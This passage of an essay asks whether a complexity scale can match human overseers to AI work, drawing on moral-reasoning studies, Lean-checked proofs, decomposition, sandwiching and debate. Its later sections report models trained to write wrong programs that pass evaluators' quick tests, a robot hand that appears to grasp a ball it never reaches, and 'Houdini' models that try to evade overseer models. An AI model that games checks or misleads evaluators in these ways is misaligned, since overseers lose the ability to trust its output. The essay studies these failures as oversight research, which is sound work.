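Zhou and colleagues observe that models may solve extremely hard college-level mathematics but struggle with some basic arithmetic. If that pattern is common, real models like model B exist.

A test based on Benjamin Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks learning tasks from simple recall upwards, produced a similarly odd result. In *Hierarchical Prompting Taxonomy*, Budagam, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave models up to five kinds of prompt for each question. The simplest only assigned the model a role, and the most complex supplied background knowledge. A question's score was the level of the first prompt that led to a right answer.

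Among the reasoning and coding tests, grade-school mathematics had the highest average score, 3.20, above programming problems and MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, including law and computer science. Most people would find the school problems easiest. The test format may explain part of the result, because MMLU gives four options per question and five independent guesses would include the right one 76% of the time. The scores also measure how much help a model needs, which is different from the order of the task.

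The studies by Endo and by Xiao and colleagues placed language models on Kohlberg's and Kegan's stages by rating what the models wrote. They don't help determine whether one scale fits both people and models, because they didn't compare which tasks are hard for each.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We?*, found that AI models performed unevenly across the stages of a single task. They gave models 97 problems from a Chinese postgraduate contest in mathematical modelling, which involves turning a real-world question into equations, solving them and testing the answer. The models were close to expert level at identifying and framing the problem. They scored about 4 to 6 out of 10 for building and solving the mathematical model, and only 2 to 3 for writing the code and validating the results. Larger models had the same weaknesses.

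Commons and Richards hold that finding a problem requires a higher order than solving it. If so, these models did best at the highest-order part. However, Liu and colleagues scored each phase against its own criteria, so a low score for code and a high one for framing don't prove that coding was harder. A model may also be able to describe a problem convincingly by imitating similar descriptions, whereas code has to work.

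The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. Models have improved a great deal since, so the results don't show which simple tasks, if any, the models of late 2026 still fail. Higher scores wouldn't settle whether the scale is invariant either, because a model can improve on every task while its order of difficulty still differs from the order for people.

### Does a model have a stage?

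One could conclude that an uneven AI model has no stage. Under the MHC, a higher-order action organises lower-order ones, so anyone who can solve a pair of equations should be able to do the algebra required. If a model can solve the equations but can't do the algebra, the task's order doesn't describe how the model solved them, and a stage doesn't indicate what else it can do. An overseer would need a profile like those of Zhou and colleagues, or a record of how the model performs on each kind of work.

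A defender of the MHC could reply that the theory never promised a single stage. Commons and colleagues define stage relative to a set of tasks:

stage(S, A) = the highest order of task in the set A that performer S completes

A model could therefore be at stage 12 in mathematics and stage 10 in database design. But Leite and colleagues (including Commons), who also use the MHC, write that the highest-order task an individual can solve, "independently of the domain", determines their stage.

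Variation between domains can explain why a model is good at algebra and bad at databases, but it explains less well why a model fails at the simple steps of its own algebra. An analyst could call those steps a separate domain, but if every surprising failure gets its own domain, the theory no longer predicts anything.

Some failures on "simple" tasks are consistent with the theory. Multiplying two 30-digit numbers is low on the scale, but it takes so many steps that anyone might make a mistake. A fairer test would use the steps of a short solution, such as the subtraction used to solve the pair of equations discussed earlier. If a model reliably solved the pair but often got that subtraction wrong when asked to do it separately, it would probably be solving the equations another way, such as by recalling a similar problem.

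The definition of stage also requires only one success, which is a bigger problem for machines than for people because anyone can rerun a machine many times. If a model has a 1% chance of completing a metasystematic task, the probability that it succeeds at least once in 500 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%. It would then be at stage 12 despite failing 99% of the time. Requiring a minimum success rate, such as the 50% that Zhou and colleagues use, would avoid this.

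With a threshold and tests from the field where the model will work, a stage could still indicate the most complex work the model regularly gets right. A company could use that as a rough warning that the model's work may be too complex for some overseers to check, but it wouldn't show them where to look for mistakes. An engineer who assumes that a model able to compare two database designs can also subtract one from a stock count may check the comparison but not the subtraction.

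## Whether people can judge reasoning above their own stage

Assigning overseers by stage makes sense only if people's judgement becomes unreliable somewhere above their own stage. Much of the direct evidence comes from research on moral reasoning, where psychologists asked people to evaluate arguments more advanced than their own.

Most of this research uses Kohlberg's stages. At stage 1, people justify an action by whether it brings punishment, and at stage 2 by what they get in return. At stage 3 they appeal to what family and friends expect, at stage 4 to the needs of society as a whole, and at stage 5 to the rights and agreements that laws ought to serve. Commons matches stage 3 to the abstract order (9), stage 4 to the systematic order (11) and stage 5 to the metasystematic order (12). The formal order (10) falls halfway between stages 3 and 4, so a difference of one Kohlberg stage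 can equal a difference of two orders.

### Liking an argument without being able to explain it

In 1969, James Rest, Elliot Turiel and Kohlberg gave schoolchildren advice about moral dilemmas at three levels: one stage below the child's own reasoning, one stage above it, and two stages above it. The children had to restate the advice and say which they thought was best. Rest followed this with a study of older students in 1973.

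*Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task* (Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden, 2001) describes the general pattern in such experiments. People preferred reasoning above their own stage and rejected reasoning below it, but they could accurately paraphrase arguments only up to one stage above their own.

Someone who prefers an argument without being able to explain it may approve it, whereas someone who found it confusing would know to ask for help. This is worrying for oversight because a rater comparing two AI answers could reward the more sophisticated one without having checked either.

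Lawrence Walker, Brian de Vries and Shelley Bichard objected in 1984 that people might only have been responding to impressive language, since advanced arguments tend to use longer words and sentences. They also criticised earlier studies for leaving out some stages. In their experiment, people chose between pairs of statements from five stages, and the pattern remained after the researchers controlled for the difficulty of the language. The researchers also measured each person's stage and understanding separately, so they could compare choices people understood with choices they didn't.

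Not every test found the pattern. Rest had 47 people rank statements from all six of Kohlberg's original stages, and the results were unclear. Boom and colleagues attribute this to the small sample.

### Sorting arguments from simplistic to wise

Boom and colleagues ran a much larger ranking study, with 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian school students. The students sorted nine reasons for an action from "simplistic" to "wise", whether or not they agreed with the action. Each reason represented a different stage from 1 to 5 or a half-stage in between. All nine supported the same choice and were about the same length, and the sentences didn't become significantly more complex at later stages. The students sorted three sets of reasons, two of which concerned Heinz, a man who could save a life by stealing a drug.

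Most of the students also took a questionnaire that estimated their own stage. The table shows how closely each group's rankings matched Kohlberg's order. The last column roughly converts the correlations into the share of pairs that a student put in the expected order, where guessing would give 50%.

| Students' own stage | Students | Average age | Correlation with Kohlberg's order | Pairs in the expected order |
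|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 45 | 15.1 | .33 | 61% |
| 3 | 234 | 19.2 | .48 | 67% |
| 3/4 | 163 | 22.9 | .62 | 72% |

Students at later stages did better, but even the most advanced group put more than a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order. Only 2 of the 749 students gave the same ranking for all three sets.

The students agreed most about the lowest stages. On average, the university students clearly distinguished the full stages up to stage 4, but not stage 4 from stage 5. The younger school students told them apart up to about stage 3 and ranked the rest almost at random. This is the best evidence in these studies that people judge arguments less well as the arguments become more advanced, and that this decline starts at a higher stage for more advanced judges.

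The limit was somewhat above the students' own stage, however. The first group of university students averaged about 3.25 on the questionnaire but could distinguish arguments up to stage 4. By Commons's matching of stages to orders, stage 4 is about one and a half orders above their average. The true distance may be smaller, because the questionnaire had no statements above stage 4 and could have underestimated the most advanced students.

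Commons and Richards (2002), in *Organizing Components into Combinations*, suggest that people might never perceive a stage of performance above their own. The moral studies count against a strong version of this idea, because people who saw no difference would have no reason to prefer the higher stage. The studies better fit a weaker version, in which people notice that an argument is more advanced than their own but can't tell how much more. The university students were an exception even to this version, because they ranked reasons halfway between stages 4 and 5 lower than expected. Boom and colleagues can't explain this result.

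### Inability or disagreement?

Equal average ranks don't prove that people can't tell two stages apart. If half the students consistently ranked stage 4 above stage 5 and the other half consistently did the opposite, the two stages would get the same average rank even though every student could tell them apart.

Nicholas Emler and colleagues argued that the difference between stages 4 and 5, at the top of the scale, reflects politics, with conservatives preferring appeals to social order and liberals preferring appeals to rights. Boom and colleagues concede that they can't completely rule this out, but reply that politics would not easily explain why the average flattens out at a lower stage for younger and less advanced students.

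Reading ability is another possible explanation. Boom and colleagues controlled for sentence complexity but not for how well each student read. Students evaluated ready-made statements in both the sorting task and the questionnaire, so good readers could have done well on both. Other studies have found correlations of up to .49 between verbal intelligence and measures of moral reasoning.

The groups in the table also differed in age and country. But questionnaire scores predicted sorting within a single group too, with a correlation of .42 among the first group of university students and .33 among the younger school students. The scores account for 18% and 11% of the variation in how well these students sorted the reasons, too little to predict how a particular person will do.

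### Understanding, restating and judging

An overseer may need to do three different things with an argument:

- Understand it, which means seeing how its parts fit together well enough to say what would follow if one of them changed.
- Restate it in other words.
- Judge it, which means telling a sound argument from an unsound one of the same order.

The early moral studies tested understanding by asking people to restate arguments. This is convenient, but a paraphrase can stay so close to the original that it hides gaps in understanding. People may also understand an argument that they can't put into words.

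People can recognise the structure of an argument and restate it accurately but still misjudge it. Suppose an AI agent defends its plan to give each region of the online shop a separate stock count: "When the connection fails, the central design stops taking orders. The regional design takes every order and cancels none." An engineer could see that this compares two designs, and could restate it accurately, without noticing that it judges the central design during a connection failure and the regional design when the connection works. During a failure, the regional design will sometimes have to cancel orders.

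The sorting task couldn't measure this ability. Students sorted two sets of reasons about Heinz, one for stealing the drug and one against, and each set contained a reason for every stage. A student could therefore sort both sets perfectly without knowing what Heinz should do. Boom and colleagues expect people to recognise reasoning below their own stage as defective, but they mean that its form is inadequate, not that it contains a mistake.

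The moral studies show which kinds of argument people find wise, but we can't assume that people detect errors equally well. To find out where judgement fails, researchers would need to give each reader pairs of arguments, one sound and one flawed. The two arguments in a pair would be of the same order, and the pairs would be at several distances from the reader's stage.

### Recognising informed consent

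Medical consent, one of many fields in which Commons and colleagues have arranged tasks by complexity, provides a test closer to the MHC. One task describes seven doctors who recommend the same treatment in different ways. Some inform their patients by describing the options and side effects and asking the patient to explain them back, and some leave the decision to the patient. Commons treats informing and consenting as two systems, so recognising either one is systematic (11). Recognising that consent depends on being informed coordinates the two, so it is metasystematic (12).

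Eighteen adults with postgraduate education rated how similar the two doctors were in each of ten pairs. In the pair designed to be most similar, both doctors asked for consent without properly informing the patient. Seven people gave this pair their single highest rating, and six rated it equal first with one other pair. The other five either rated it equal first with more than one other pair or rated another pair higher.

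The analysis treats each of the seven perfect results as statistically significant (p = .015), but that p-value is far too low. A person who chose one of the ten pairs at random would be right 10% of the time. The .015 comes from a correction that adds one imaginary hit and one imaginary correct rejection to each person's record, which changes the probability from 1 in 10 to 1 in 66.

The group result is more convincing. If all 18 people had chosen at random, about two would have been right, and the chance of seven or more being right would have been about one in a thousand. So some participants noticed the similarity, but the test can't reliably show which ones.

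Their mistakes fit the theory less well. The theory predicts that someone who reasons at the systematic order will confuse the target pair with the two doctors who both informed their patients, because that pair is similar at that order. Judging by the scores, only two of the six people who gave a tied rating chose that pair, and the other four chose a pair that wasn't supposed to look similar.

Participants could also reach the right answer in a simpler way, without considering how consent depends on information. The two target doctors match on every action the researchers coded, and no other pair does, so participants could list what each doctor did and pick the two lists that matched.

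Even a perfect score wouldn't show the judgement an overseer needs, because the ratings measured which doctors were alike, not which had obtained valid consent. A participant could notice that two doctors did the same thing without realising that both had done something wrong.

### The same person with and without help

Four of the participants who missed the pattern noticed some of it when the interviewer prompted them, as Fischer's skill theory would predict. Fischer distinguished a person's functional level, which they reach on their own, from their optimal level, which they reach with support. Support means that somebody supplies key parts of the task without doing it for the person, for example by showing them a good answer just beforehand. In Fischer's research, a child could act out a more complex story just after an adult demonstrated it, but returned to a simpler one when the support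 was gone.

An overseer therefore has a range instead of a single limit. *The Concept of Domain in Developmental Analyses of Hierarchical Complexity* (2008) applies the same idea to the MHC's stages. An engineer might reason at the formal order when reviewing code alone and at the systematic order when a colleague asks what happens if two customers buy at the same moment. A test that included such questions would overestimate how well the engineer reasons when working alone.

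Reading someone else's argument is a form of support, because the writer has already put the parts together. This may explain why people can paraphrase arguments a stage above their own, a result that Boom and colleagues find puzzling. It also means that an overseer who can follow an AI's explanation of a fault or solution might not have been able to find it without that help.

Commons and Richards hold that a person either completes a task of a given order or doesn't, with no partial success. This is compatible with Fischer's range, because support could change how often someone succeeds without producing partial successes. They count performance as consolidated only when someone succeeds at least 95% of the time, and as transitional below that. An engineer who solves 80% of systematic problems would still be in transition to the systematic order.

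They also predict which mistakes people make during the transition. At first, people combine the lower actions without a clear pattern. Next they apply the new combination too widely, so they catch real cases but also raise many false alarms. Then they apply it too narrowly, which avoids false alarms but misses real cases. A reviewer learning to find faults that depend on two causes might first reject many safe changes and later approve some dangerous ones. The drop in false alarms could make the reviewer look more competent even while missing more dangerous changes.

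The evidence for this sequence is thin. Commons and Richards could assign each statement in their interviews to one of the steps, but they acknowledge that this doesn't establish the sequence.

### How many variables people can relate at once

The psychologist Graeme Halford proposed a different limit, based on relational complexity, which is the number of variables a person has to relate at once. "Larger than" relates two variables. Addition relates three, because any two of the numbers in a + b = c determine the third. A proportion such as 2/3 = 6/9 relates four. People can reduce the load by treating several variables as one or by dealing with them in sequence, so the count includes only the variables they have to consider together.

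In 2005, Halford and three colleagues tested how many variables people can process together by asking them to interpret graphs of interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on others. In a two-way interaction, for example, people might prefer chocolate cake to carrot cake when the cakes are fresh but not when they are frozen. A three-way interaction adds another condition, such as whether the cakes have icing. Accuracy and speed fell from three-way to four-way interactions, and people did no better than chance with five-way interactions. The researchers concluded that people can process at most about four variables together.

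The fault in the shop's payment code is a three-way interaction between the lock, the timing of purchases and the remaining stock. If overselling also depended on the customer's region and connection state, an engineer would face a five-way interaction, but could still run a test script or examine one region at a time.

If the limit on relational complexity is about the same for most adults, a company can't use it to choose between two reviewers, as it might use stage. But the company could use it to identify work that nobody should try to check in their head.

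Pascual-Leone argued in 1998 that counting relations isn't enough to determine how much mental effort a task demands. His counterexamples included the balance scale, the Tower of Hanoi and problems about proportions. He also disputed the claim by Halford's group that it was the first to analyse tasks this way.

Counting variables would miss the effect of misleading words, such as those in the chemistry questions. The 2005 experiment avoids part of Pascual-Leone's criticism, because the researchers fixed the number of interacting variables when they designed the graphs. In ordinary work, however, an analyst would have to decide what counts as a separate variable, and an expert might see one familiar pattern where a beginner sees four facts.

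### Grading jobs by their longest task

Elliott Jaques, a Canadian psychoanalyst who studied organisations, graded jobs instead of arguments. He graded each job by its time span, which is the time from when a manager assigns the job's longest task to when that task is due. The boundaries between his levels are at three months and at one, two, five, ten and twenty years. A shop assistant whose longest task takes a week is at the lowest level, and a director responsible for a seven-year project is at the fifth.

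Jaques held that managers should be exactly one level above the people they manage. A manager at the same level has no wider view to offer, and one several levels higher will struggle to give useful guidance. This assumes that managers can handle more complex work than their staff, whereas the complexity gap is meant for cases where the overseer may be at a lower level than the AI system.

Much of the testing concerned pay. Jaques reported that people in different occupations tended to name similar pay as fair if their jobs had the same time span. Roy Richardson also found a strong relationship between time span and fair pay in a 1971 study at Honeywell, an American manufacturer. These results suggest that time span reflects how much responsibility people feel a job carries, though they may partly reflect convention, since senior staff have longer projects and are expected to earn more. The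 results don't show that a manager one level up is better at finding mistakes than one at the same level, which is the claim that matters for oversight.

Time span can also be a poor guide to complexity. A forester may wait forty years for a stand of trees to mature, while a surgeon may have to weigh several interacting risks in a minute. Jaques could reply that the forester must plan for decades of uncertain weather and prices, but time span would still make the surgeon's work look too simple. Researchers who measure AI systems by task length avoid this particular problem by counting the time a skilled person would need to do the work, not the time until the result is due. On Jaques's scale, an engineer with one afternoon to review the payment code would be working at the lowest level, even though finding the fault is a systematic task.

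## Why checking a task can be easier than doing it

An overseer who couldn't have produced a piece of work may still be able to check it. Suppose an AI model solves the equations x + y = 10 and x − y = 4 and gets x = 7 and y = 3. Finding that answer is a systematic task (order 11) because it combines two relations. To check it, the overseer only has to work out 7 + 3 and 7 − 3, which is primary arithmetic (order 7). Comparing the overseer with the order of the model's work would suggest that checking the answer takes an expert, even though a child could do it.

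### What the overseer has to confirm

The order of complexity of a check depends on the claim being checked. If the AI's answer is that x + y = 10 and 2x + 2y = 21 have no solution, the overseer cannot confirm it by trying out numbers. They have to double the first equation and see that it contradicts the second. That step organises two relations, so checking the answer is as complex as producing it.

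Checking a task can also be more complex than doing it. An agent might follow the rule "if a line of code makes customers wait, delete it" and remove the lock from an online shop's payment code. Following the rule is a primary task, but deciding whether the shop needs the lock is a systematic one.

The table shows the complexity gap for an engineer at the formal stage (10).

| AI's output | Order of producing it | Order of checking it | Complexity gap |
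|---|---|---|---|
| "x is 7 and y is 3" | 11 | 7 | −3 |
| "These equations have no solution" | 11 | 11 | +1 |
| Deleting the lock by a simple rule | 7 | 11 | +1 |

If the company instead used the order of complexity of producing the work, the gaps would be +1, +1 and −3. It would then send the easy check to a specialist and let the engineer approve the dangerous deletion.

Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prefers to think about supervising agents on hard tasks rather than supervising agents smarter than us, but calls the two equivalent in some sense. They differ when it comes to checking, because a smart agent's work can be easier to check than a crude one's.

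### A proof that a machine checked

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 is an extreme case of work that is hard to do but easy to check. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, a puzzle with a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule gives a position for each of three switches and is satisfied if at least one of them is in the given position. The puzzle is to decide whether some setting of the switches satisfies every rule.

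Anyone can check a proposed setting of the switches by going through the rules one at a time. Finding one that satisfies every rule is much harder, because n switches have 2^n possible settings. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that every algorithm needs exponentially many steps on the hardest puzzles, at least 2^(cn) for some constant c greater than zero.

OpenAI's model found an algorithm that breaks this limit. With n switches and m rules, it takes at most

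(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

steps, where O hides constant factors. As n grows, log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c.

OpenAI also released a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Each step is simple, but there are very many, so most of the complexity that Lean handles is horizontal. When the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) two days after the announcement, he had not verified the proof but already considered it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false.

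Understanding the proof takes longer. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that Impagliazzo found OpenAI's first version completely unreadable, and that a group of experts rewrote it before its release. They plan to produce a fully readable proof and hold an in-person review meeting in 2027.

People could check proofs without understanding them long before Lean. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours on a manuscript as a graduate student in 1985, until he felt he had checked every step. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind the proof, he "had nothing". In the MHC's terms, checking the steps without seeing how they are organised is a lower-order task.

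A Lean check may be enough to accept a theorem before understanding its proof. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, presumes that an AI proof of a problem he had left open is correct, partly because it reportedly has a Lean version, but expects to need time to digest it. Someone who wants to extend a proof, or to know why it works, has to reconstruct how it is organised, and Lean doesn't help much with that. *Even more on AI and math* describes an AI's solution to one of its author's own open problems that seemed well written but was a struggle to read, with little intuition and a lot of new notation.

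### What a person still has to judge

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to judge whether that statement is the intended one. A reader commenting on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) wrote that formal verification doesn't answer "did I write down the right thing?"

A small change in wording can make a theorem worthless. Compare these two statements:

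- There is a program that, for every 3-SAT puzzle, gives the right answer within the time limit.
- For every 3-SAT puzzle, there is a program that gives the right answer within the time limit.

The first statement would refute the hypothesis if the time limit is low enough. The second is true of any puzzle, however hard, because if one program always prints "yes" and another always prints "no", one of them will be right. Lean would accept a correct proof of either statement. To tell them apart, a reader has to see how the program, the puzzle and the time limit depend on one another, which is arguably a systematic task. An analyst might place the refutation at order 12 or 13, which would make the check simpler than the work but still too hard for many people.

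Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, carried out this check the day after the announcement, without judging the proof. He found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result. Its bound is weaker than the paper's but still low enough to refute the hypothesis. He also calculated that the algorithm behind the paper's main bound tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 switches and rules. No computer could store such a puzzle, so anyone expecting faster software from the result would be mistaken, even though the theorem is true.

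OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, also needed careful reading. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the published result was narrower than the announcement suggested. It establishes statements C and D of the official prize problem, which allow an outside force to act on the fluid. Anyone who thought the proof covered a fluid with no outside force would have overestimated the result.

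Writing a formal proof can be laborious even when the mathematics is easy. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the example of a short calculation that a computer can obviously do quickly. Proving in Lean that it is quick is very complicated, because the proof has to account for how an idealised computer would carry out each operation. AI models increasingly do this work, but only for claims that somebody can state exactly.

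### Judging research proposals

Nobody has defined exactly what makes a research project worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied how well people and AI models judge research projects. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research, then asked ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field to score them from 1 to 5.

Judging proposals may be more complex than writing one in this case. A proposal describes one experiment and what its results would mean, which could be systematic work. Choosing between two proposals means comparing both plans and the problems they address, which looks metasystematic (12). These are only estimates, since the researchers didn't score the proposals' complexity.

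Before the researchers discussed the proposals, their preferences matched those of colleagues 53% of the time, about what chance would give. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% for judgements that the researcher was strongly confident in, but these were fewer than a fifth of the total, and agreement across all judgements was 49%.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. They based this estimate on 85 pairs, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 68 to 86%. Since they selected pairs with a clear difference, 77% is probably too high for the choices a research manager usually faces.

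The figure measures agreement between experts, and experts can agree on a project that turns out badly. They can also disagree for reasons unrelated to complexity, such as which risks they consider most urgent. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the experts had about ten minutes to read and discuss each proposal, which may be too short to form a considered opinion.

An AI reviewer would not have solved the problem. The best model in the study, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time. The other models did no better than chance, including Opus 4.6, which had written the proposals. This fits the idea that judging proposals is harder than writing them, though Opus 4.6 may just have had different preferences from the researchers.

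### When an easy check stops working

A simple check is useful only while it catches mistakes, and training a model can make the check miss them. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators mostly tested programs on simple inputs instead of working through the code. In an early trial, they wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program. To imitate this, the researchers rewarded the model during training for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem.

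Before training, an incorrect program usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, incorrect programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests. Evaluators approved 29.6% of incorrect programs before training and 47.9% after, although they spent slightly more time on each one after training.

The trained model's incorrect programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job). Evaluators therefore relied even more on tests, which the model had learned to pass, so running a few tests was no longer a reliable way to judge a program. The order of the checking task depends on which simple checks still work, so it can rise even when the programming problems stay the same, as they did here.

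In the experiment with questions about a story, the share of wrong answers that people approved rose even more, from 41.0% to 65.1%. Chandna and colleagues found training faults that weaken both results, especially this one. Wen and colleagues also report that a model misled people far less often when it was rewarded for actually being correct.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) discusses a robot hand that got a good rating because the evaluator believed it had grasped a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. The paper proposes modelling what evaluators believe they saw, so that training can apply their rating to that behaviour instead of the real one. This could correct for an evaluator's mistake even if the evaluator never notices it, but it requires knowing what the evaluator believed.

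Prolific, a company that supplies human raters, reports more encouraging data. Its raters favoured the more effective answer over the longer or more flattering one by about 2.5 to 1. But combining everyone's preferences into one training signal still rewarded flattery, at more than twice its true effect. Prolific has an interest in showing that human raters are good, and a preference for effective answers doesn't show that people can find a hidden bug.

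### Checking the parts and trusting the whole

Helper functions make a program easier to check because a reviewer can examine them one at a time. Several proposals for scalable oversight apply the same idea, called decomposition, by splitting work that is too complex for people to judge into parts they can judge.

*Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér et al., 2025) proposes training a very capable AI to split a task into parts. A less capable AI, which people keep in line with their values, solves each part and judges the solution. The capable AI combines the solutions, and a program checks the final result for correctness. Nobody judges whether the whole is acceptable to people. The method relies on what Mai and colleagues call the part-to-complete generalization hypothesis: if the parts fit people's values, the whole will too.

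They illustrate how this could fail with an agent that has to book a restaurant for a group. One part of its program asks a person which restaurants they like, another finds a restaurant that everyone likes, and the last books a table. Each part works properly. But if the agent books every restaurant anyone mentions before looking for one they all like, five people who each name three restaurants, with no overlap, end up with fifteen tables.

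Mai and colleagues suggest limiting how the AI can combine parts. In their example, banning loops inside other loops would have prevented the mistake. But a single loop that booked each person's first choice would be allowed and could still book five tables. They also suggest showing the judge a summary of the whole solution, which would help only if the summary included the order of the steps.

They also suggest not making the parts too simple, because simpler parts push more of the logic into the step that combines them. The MHC leads to the same conclusion, because splitting a systematic task into formal parts gives people formal tasks to check, but combining the parts is still a systematic task.

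### When people can only judge short pieces

Yan and Lipton analyse decomposition mathematically in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that people give reliable feedback only on outputs below a certain size. For example, a person might be able to judge an outline of ten arguments or a single argument of 200 words, but not the whole 2,000-word essay. One part of the AI writes the outline, and other parts write the arguments.

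If people give numerical scores, they only need to score the individual arguments. The outline writer can add up these scores to learn which arguments are worth including. Small flaws in the arguments then add up instead of multiplying. The guarantee requires that each argument get a large bonus for making its assigned point in the outline. With these numbers, the bonus is at least 4,000 and good writing adds at most 200, so good writing can never make up for missing the point.

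If people only say which of two versions they prefer, judging the arguments may not be enough. Suppose they prefer version A1 of one argument to version A2, and version B1 of another to version B2. The A versions could be worth 9 and 8 and the B versions 3 and 2, or the A versions could be worth 3 and 2 and the B versions 9 and 8. The preferences would be the same in both cases, so somebody has to compare outlines to decide which argument belongs in the essay.

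People can compare outlines more easily if they imagine that every argument will be written perfectly. But the AI then learns more slowly, because its real arguments are worse than the imagined ones. Under Yan and Lipton's bounds, halving the part of the error that depends on comparisons of arguments then takes 16 times as many of those comparisons. It takes 4 times as many when people judge outlines by how well the AI currently writes.

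The limit in this model is on size, so it describes horizontal complexity better than layers of organisation. It also assumes the goals are good. The AI learns to match the best essay that follows the available goals, but bad goals still lead to a bad essay.

An argument's score can depend on everything written before it, so the ninth argument could score lower for contradicting the second. But the person scoring the ninth would need to remember the second, and the essay was split up so that no one would have to keep all of it in mind.

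### Errors at the joins

When a task ranks above its parts in the MHC, the parts must be arranged correctly, so someone can get every part right and still fail the task by combining them wrongly. The MHC guarantees that such errors are possible, but it can't show how common they are.

Reviewers could easily miss a bug in the payment code if they each checked only one part. Suppose each purchase has three parts: read the stock count, take the payment, and write back the count minus one. Three reviewers test one part each and find nothing wrong. But without a lock, two overlapping purchases of the last copy can both read a count of one and both write back zero.

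The final count looks normal, so even a test of the whole system would miss the error if it only checked for negative stock. The test would have to compare the number of copies sold with the number the shop had. Whoever writes that test needs to have thought about how the purchases interact.

Another solution is to state how the parts must fit together. The shop could require that a purchase write a new count only if the stored count still equals the one it read, and that nothing can change the count between the comparison and the write. A reviewer could then test the last part alone by changing the count beforehand and checking whether the code refuses to continue. This test is much simpler than finding the original fault, but an engineer must first understand the fault well enough to write the requirement.

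Checking a Lean proof part by part is safe because every step states exactly what it depends on. The computer checks the steps and how they fit together, so people only have to judge the final statement. Most software and nearly all research proposals leave some dependencies unstated. Splitting up such work reduces how much each person has to read, but someone still has to check how the parts interact.

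Splitting work into more parts also creates more places where it can go wrong. Three parts form 3 pairs that might interact, while twenty parts form 190. Most of those pairs may be harmless, but a reviewer who sees only one part can't tell which ones are.

To measure how often these errors occur, researchers would need experiments in which people approve the parts and experts then examine the whole. Yan and Lipton's results are purely mathematical, and Mai and colleagues propose such an experiment but don't carry it out. Their project page, *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks*, still lists whether good parts make a good whole as a central question.

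## How oversight research already measures the gap

Oversight researchers have used a method called sandwiching since 2022. An experiment in which people approve the parts of a piece of work and experts then examine the whole would be one form of it. Researchers also rate overseers the way chess players are rated, calculate how much of its ability a strong model keeps when a weak one trains it, and measure how long a task an AI system can complete. None of these methods counts layers of organisation, so a complexity score might add something.

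### Sandwiching

A sandwiching experiment uses a model that is better at a task than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts supervise the model, and the experts grade the results. Bowman and colleagues, who built on a 2021 proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, divide the work into two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts try to get good answers out of the model without expert help. In the outer loop, the researchers use the experts' grades to improve the supervision method, then run the inner loop again.

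Suppose the non-experts get 50% of the questions right alone, the model gets 65%, the non-experts with the model's help get 75%, and the experts get 95%. Supervision would then add 10 points to the model's own score but still leave it 20 points below the experts' score.

Bowman and colleagues tried a very simple method: they let people chat with the model before answering. The questions came from MMLU and from a test about long stories that participants had too little time to read. Although the model was unreliable, people who used it did substantially better than they did alone, and better than the model did alone.

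Later experiments replaced the chat with a debate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Julian Michael and colleagues, 2023), judges answered questions about a story they couldn't read. They were right 84% of the time when two people who had read it argued for opposite answers, and 74% of the time when only one person argued, for an answer that was right half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Akbir Khan and colleagues, 2024) used language models as the debaters. Its human judges got 88% right, compared with 60% for people who saw no arguments.

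Research on simpler kinds of help is less encouraging. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which people checked answers from a model that they knew was usually right, and the methods tested had no overall advantage. Seeing arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong, but people who researched a question online became more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. The paper also reanalyses earlier, more hopeful data and concludes that people probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

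In all the experiments with stories, the researchers made the judges weaker by withholding the text or the time to read it. A judge who can't see the story lacks information, but might follow the reasoning well if given the text. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024), who used language models as judges, found that debate beat having the judge answer directly when the judge lacked the text, but the results were mixed on tasks where nothing was withheld. The mixed results are the relevant ones for an engineer who has the whole database design but can't see how its parts interact.

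Sandwiching measures failed supervision directly, which no complexity score does. It shows little about why supervision failed, though, because ignorance, haste and failure to follow the argument all produce the same wrong answer. It also only works when someone can grade the answers, so it can't measure oversight of work beyond every expert.

### Rating overseers like chess players

The Elo ratings in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* come from games between two AI models: a "Guard", which acts as overseer, and a "Houdini", which tries to evade it. The researchers have every Guard play every Houdini, then find the ratings that best reproduce the results. The probability that the Guard wins is

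P = 1/(1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating)/400))

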